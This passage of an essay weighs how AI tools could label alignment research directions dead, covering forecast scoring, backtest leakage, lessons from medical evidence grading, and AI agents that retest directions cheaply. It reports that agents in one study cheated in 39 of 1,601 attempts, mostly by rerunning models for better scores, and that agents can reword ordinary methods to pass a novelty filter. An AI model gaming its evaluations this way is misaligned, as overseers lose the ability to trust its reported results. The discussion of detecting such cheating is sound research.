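The share of dead labels that are false also depends on how many of a field's abandoned directions were good. The tool in the example labels 90% of bad directions dead and 15% of good ones. If only 5 of the 100 abandoned directions were good, fewer than 1% of its roughly 86 dead labels would be false. If 40 were good, 10% would be false. With a success worth 50, the same tool would justify closing directions in the first field but not in the second. Funders therefore need to estimate the base rate of good directions as well as the tool's error rates, and the available counts of revivals are a poor basis for estimating that rate.

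The quality of the test matters too. A test that misses half the good directions would be worth only 1 unit in the original example, so funders would gain nothing by running it. A firmer label would not solve this problem, so they would need a better test.

### Claims that can turn out wrong

Nobody can score a verdict that a research direction is "dead", so a tool should instead give a probability for a claim with a deadline, such as "by June 30, 2027, a published SAE probe will match linear probes on DeepMind's unfamiliar prompts." If the tool is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims it rates at 10% will come true.

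The Brier score is the usual way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and its outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if not), so lower is better. In a hypothetical example, three tools forecast the same four claims, and only the last claim came true.

| Claim | Outcome | Tool that issues verdicts | Tool that gives the base rate | Tool that discriminates |
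|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.055 |

The second tool is perfectly calibrated, since one claim in four came true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the four directions. Developers should therefore publish the Brier score as well as the calibration, and compare it with the score a tool would get by always giving the base rate.

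Under the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But the score barely penalizes a tool for declaring rare events impossible. If 4% of claims come true, a tool that always answers 0% scores 0.0400, and one that always answers 4% scores 0.0384. A logarithmic score separates the two more sharply, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens.

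A developer can also game a ranking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool that gambles can rank above a better forecaster. Suppose ten claims all depend on whether one new training method works, which has a 50% chance. An honest tool gives each claim 50% and scores 0.25. A tool that gives all ten 100% has an expected score of 0.5, which is twice as bad, but it has a 50% chance of a perfect score and first place. Counting linked claims as one and scoring tools over several years would make this harder. Someone other than the developer should also choose the claims, because the developer could pick easy ones.

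AI models are good forecasters in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with people who have exceptional forecasting records, although it extrapolates from predictions those people made in 2024. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the Brier score (lower is better) on questions from prediction markets at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in showing that they do better. Neither comparison covers research directions. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model can simply copy the odds from a prediction market, which it could rarely do for alignment directions because few of them have a market.

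### Backtests and how they leak

Researchers can use a backtest instead of waiting years to see whether the tool's claims are correct. They give the tool only the literature up to some past date, ask it to forecast what happened next, and score the answers immediately. Wen and colleagues tested their model this way, and limited its search for related papers to those published before June 2024.

The tool must not have learned the outcome in training. Anyone who asks a current model how neural networks looked in 1975 is asking a model that is itself a neural network and has read about their success. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, worked out how much such knowledge distorts the score. Suppose the model's honest forecast would have an error of b, and what it remembers pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way toward the truth. The remaining error is (1 − w)²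 × b, so the model's score improves by

b × w × (2 − w)

With w = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright, so a vague memory of it is enough to spoil a backtest.

Remembered outcomes distort the tool's measured accuracy most for directions that were revived. If a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given a direction a 10% chance and it succeeded, the squared error is 0.81. A partial memory that moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome cuts this error by about 0.61. If the direction failed, the squared error is 0.01, and the same partial memory cuts it by less than 0.01. A tool could therefore appear excellent at spotting neglected ideas because it remembers which ones became famous.

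The standard check for leakage, where a model has already seen the outcomes it is asked to predict, is whether it does better on events from before its training ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that were settled after the models' training. Four of them still did better on the older questions, although they could not have memorized any answers. Models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended, and researchers cannot distinguish this from leakage by scores alone. They also need a control, such as a second model that has not seen the outcomes but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. If the control is too weak, they will overestimate the leakage.

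Questions can leak their answers too. Suppose a backtest in 2026 asks whether a direction will revive by 2035. If the backtest includes only questions that already have an answer, the answer must be yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another. They also found that search engines leak later information, even when limited to old pages. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only later. A search for early papers on neural networks would probably favor the ones that turned out to matter.

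The cleanest remedy is to train a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses a much earlier one. But later information is hard to keep out of the training text. The 1913 paper mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had information about the president in 1936. These models are also weak. Those in *DatedGPT* have 1.3 billion parameters, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) notes that such cutoffs necessarily reduce performance. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, while GPT-4.1 reached 77%. A clean backtest of an old or small model is therefore little evidence about the tool people would use. Forecasts published in advance are better evidence for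 a current tool.

### Too few settled cases

Even clean tests need enough cases. In the example where a success is worth 50, closing is right only if fewer than 2% of dead labels are false. To be 95% sure of this, funders would need to test about 150 randomly chosen directions labeled dead without a success (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05). The Shallow review lists only about 70 agendas in the whole field. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers split and merged many agendas in 2025 and expect to adapt the list again in later years, so an agenda may no longer exist in the same form when a forecast about it comes due.

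Narrower claims are much more plentiful, and Mule and colleagues could collect theirs automatically from public leaderboards. But a tool that judges one type of claim well may not judge another well, so developers should report calibration separately for each type and say when a type has too few settled cases to measure. No tool can yet have a track record that justifies closing alignment agendas based on its reports alone.

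### A record for each direction

A useful entry gives readers enough information to disagree with it. This example uses the SAE results from 2025, and the last three rows are invented.

| Part of the record | Example: SAE probes for detecting harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Kind of failure | A simpler method beat it |
| Scope | Detecting concepts that somebody has already named, not discovering new ones |
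| Strength of evidence | Two studies agree, but they share authors and mostly use the same SAEs |
| Dissent | Sam Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison |
| What would reopen it | An SAE design that recovers most of the concepts planted in artificial data |
| Forecast | 10% chance that an SAE probe matches linear probes on the same unfamiliar prompts by June 30, 2027 |
| Expiry date | June 30, 2027 |

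A language model could easily draft most of this, but someone who knows the work has to check it. Dissent takes the most effort to collect, because the tool's operators have to contact the people who did the research. The Shallow review already contacts them for most agendas it is about to demote. Proponents have a reason to object every time, so the operators could ask them for their own probability and score it alongside the tool's. Readers would soon learn from the scores whose objections to take seriously.

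The reopening condition is easy to get wrong, as the supposed "semantic barrier" in machine translation showed. An operator who dislikes a direction could also set a condition that nobody can meet. Readers should be able to propose other conditions, and no single condition should be the only way to reopen a direction.

### What medicine learned from its own labels

GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann et al., 2024) lists five things that raters consider: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. All five also apply to alignment research. Evidence is indirect, for instance, if researchers tested a method on a small model and readers want to know about a large one.

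To test whether the grades were calibrated, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) graded 160 bodies of evidence and checked whether the estimated effects stayed stable as new studies came in.

| Grade | Share experts expected to stay stable | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 86% | 71% to 76%, depending on the definition of "stable" |
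| Insufficient | At most 33% | 54% by the strictest definition |

These figures are rough, because only 17 bodies of evidence had the high grade and 24 the lowest. But the grades were also a poor guide to which results were stable: the chance that a stable result had a better grade than an unstable one was between 0.56 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. Two people grading the same evidence agreed only moderately. Since careful experts with a detailed manual got these results, a language model's "High" or "Low" needs checking before anyone relies on it. The lowest grade is more worrying for a tool that declares directions dead, because evidence with that grade held up much better than people expected.

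Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence, also had a label for closed questions. From 2006 to 2019, its editors could mark a review "stable", meaning nobody was updating it but it was likely to stay current for years. *Enough evidence and other endings* (Bastian and Hemkens, 2019) followed the 180 reviews labeled stable in 2013. By 2019, editors had returned 16 to normal status, and new studies had changed the conclusions of only 2.

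That looks like an error rate of about 1%, but the true rate is probably higher, since people had stopped updating many of the reviews and could have missed studies that would have changed them. Of the 505 reviews labelled "stable" in 2019, only 39 had the label because their conclusions seemed firm. About two thirds had it because people expected little or infrequent new research. *When is the evidence conclusive?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2022) shares a study by Babić and colleagues of 40 reviews that Cochrane had closed as conclusive. The study found that 70% of the main outcomes rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, and it could not identify any rule behind the decisions. Cochrane retired the "stable" label in 2019. It had covered both settled and neglected questions, much as "dead" does in alignment.

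A living systematic review is supposed to avoid such problems because its writers keep adding new evidence, but updating takes a lot of work, and many stop. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* found that 13 of 25 reviews had never been updated, but readers could still identify 20 of the 25 as "living" in June 2023. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) looked at 76 reviews and found that none had a notice saying it had been retired.

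*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes a better rule at *The BMJ*, which gives a living review two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue. A tool could go further and remove each label automatically on its expiry date, leaving the evidence in place. Labels would then disappear if the operators ran out of money, instead of staying up unchanged as the Longterm Wiki's ratings have. *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review* (Schunemann, 2023) accepts a lack of new studies or of resources as a reason to stop updating a review, but neither is much evidence that a research direction has failed.

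An operator could get around the rule by renewing every label without reading anything new. Each renewal should therefore list the evidence someone checked and include a new forecast.

### Letting the tool abstain

A tool doesn't have to label every direction. Suppose the tool in the opening example could rank its 75 dead labels by confidence, and that the 40 it was most confident in included 0.4 false labels on average. Testing one of those 40 directions would be worth 0.5 units, less than it costs, so funders could close them. The other 35 labels would include the remaining 2.6 false ones. Testing one of those directions would be worth about 3.7 units, so the tool would do better to abstain on them.

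When the tool abstains, funders have to judge more directions themselves. They may also treat a blank as a bad sign, especially next to a competing direction marked "High". The tool should give its reason for abstaining, such as "no test exists" or "experts disagree about what counts as success". It would currently abstain on most conceptual agendas.

A developer can make a tool look accurate by having it answer only easy questions. One remedy is to score each abstention as if the tool had answered with the base rate, which was 20% in the example. Skipping a question would then improve the tool's score only if its own answer would have scored worse than the base rate.

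### Random retests

Labeling a research direction dead can prevent the work that would disprove the label, so somebody has to deliberately fund that work. Each year, funders could choose some of the labeled directions by lottery and pay for tests of them. Random selection matters because the tool's developers would pick the most hopeless directions and proponents would pick the most promising, and neither sample would show how often the labels are wrong.

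The results need to be corrected for good directions that the retests miss. If 2 of 40 random retests succeed, and a retest of a good direction succeeds only half the time, the best estimate is that 2 / (40 × 0.5) = 10% of the labels are false. With so few successes, the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

In the opening example, each retest costs 1 unit and is worth 2, so retesting yields a net gain. If only 1% of the labels were false, each retest would lose half a unit on average, and funders would be spending that half unit to learn about the tool. The main way to cheat is to run a careless retest and report that the direction failed again. Planting a signal that the test should find would expose this, as would letting the direction's supporters help design the test.

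### Several tools that make different mistakes

Funders could also require three tools to label a direction dead before closing it. If each tool wrongly labels 15% of good directions and their mistakes are independent, all three would mislabel a given good direction only 0.3% of the time. In the example, about 58 directions would be unanimously labeled dead, and roughly 0.1% of those labels would be false.

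But tools that read the same papers will share mistakes. Suppose misleading papers cause all three tools to label the same 10% of good directions dead, and the rest of their mistakes are independent. About 2 of the 20 good directions would then get three dead labels, and 3.3% of the unanimous dead labels would be false. Using three tools instead of one would triple the cost but only lower the share of false labels from 4% to 3.3%.

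Tools from different companies may not be independent, since they can run on the same underlying model. It would help more if one tool read papers, another used reports from people who had left the research direction, and a third ran experiments. Funders can check whether the tools are independent by comparing their mistakes on claims whose outcomes are now known.

### How cheap retests have become

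Anthropic has published two studies of AI agents that run alignment experiments on their own. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave nine agents the weak-to-strong problem. It measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak supervising model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing.

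The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The study doesn't give their number, but these successes are direct evidence that alignment experts can wrongly dismiss a direction and that a retest can reveal the mistake.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as flattery and deception. The agents tried 1,601 methods, each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Their best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Excluding computing for the experiments, an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960.

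These retests suit problems with a public benchmark. Chen and colleagues contrast such problems with scalable oversight and with ARC's problem of getting a model to report what it knows, where people can't easily tell whether a method worked. So these retests work for narrow training methods, but not for the agendas where wrongly labeling a direction dead would be hardest to correct.

A failure in a small experiment can also mislead. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think the methods might work on more capable ones. The record should therefore include the model's size in the scope and list a larger model as a condition for reopening the direction. During development, the researchers also noticed that a search guided only by scores might drop a whole direction because one training run became unstable. An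 agent that read the logs could fix the settings and try again.

Successes in cheap tests need just as much care. If 150 useless methods each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, at least one almost certainly would. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score. They kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and made the agents write up each method before seeing its results, which is a good rule for human retests too. Even real gains may not carry over to production models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The budget for a retest should cover these checks.

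### How varied the agents' ideas are

Without direction, the agents mostly propose methods that are already popular in the literature. In the August study, 98% of the methods they proposed to reduce flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and 95% of those to reduce power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Running a hundred such agents would repeatedly test the popular approach and leave abandoned ones untested.

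Chen and colleagues got more unusual methods by rejecting any that another model rated too familiar. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, above the human ideas both times. In separate audits of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. A filter like this is easy to game because an agent can describe an ordinary method in unusual words.

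Assigning each agent a direction is simpler. In the April study, agents that started with different directions kept exploring different ideas and got better results than the others, which soon converged on a few approaches. The August study found no benefit from starting agents with different human ideas, so variety may not always improve the best score. But a retest is meant to test a particular direction, and an agent can't do that if it is free to switch to a more popular one. The lottery for random retests would assign the directions.

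### Why expiry dates should get shorter

An expiry date should balance the cost of retesting against the cost of noticing a change too late. Suppose a retest costs c, the chance each year that a closed direction becomes workable is h, and each year's delay in noticing costs d. Retesting every T years costs c/T a year. A change will go unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so delay costs about h × d × T/2 a year. The total is lowest when

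T = √(2c / (h × d))

With c = 1, h = 5% and d = 10, the best interval between retests is two years. If the cost of a retest falls to a quarter, the best interval falls to one year, and if it falls to a sixteenth, six months. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency doubled every three months, which would be a sixteenfold gain in a year. The cost of retests probably won't fall that fast, because people still have to check the results, but a retest date that was sensible in 2025 is likely to be too late now.

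Cheaper tests also mean that funders should close fewer directions. If a success is worth 50 units and a test costs 1 unit, closing directions labeled dead is right only when less than 2% of those labels are false. If a test costs a quarter of a unit, that threshold falls to 0.5%.

How soon a label should expire depends on why the direction failed. A valid proof stays valid, but the assumptions that connect it to real systems can stop holding. If a direction is waiting for a tool or more computing power, someone should look at it again as soon as that becomes available, even if the label hasn't expired. Agents haven't made conceptual agendas any easier to retest, so a short expiry date would only lead to hurried renewals. The operators could instead ask the people who left such an agenda, perhaps every two years, whether their reasons still apply.
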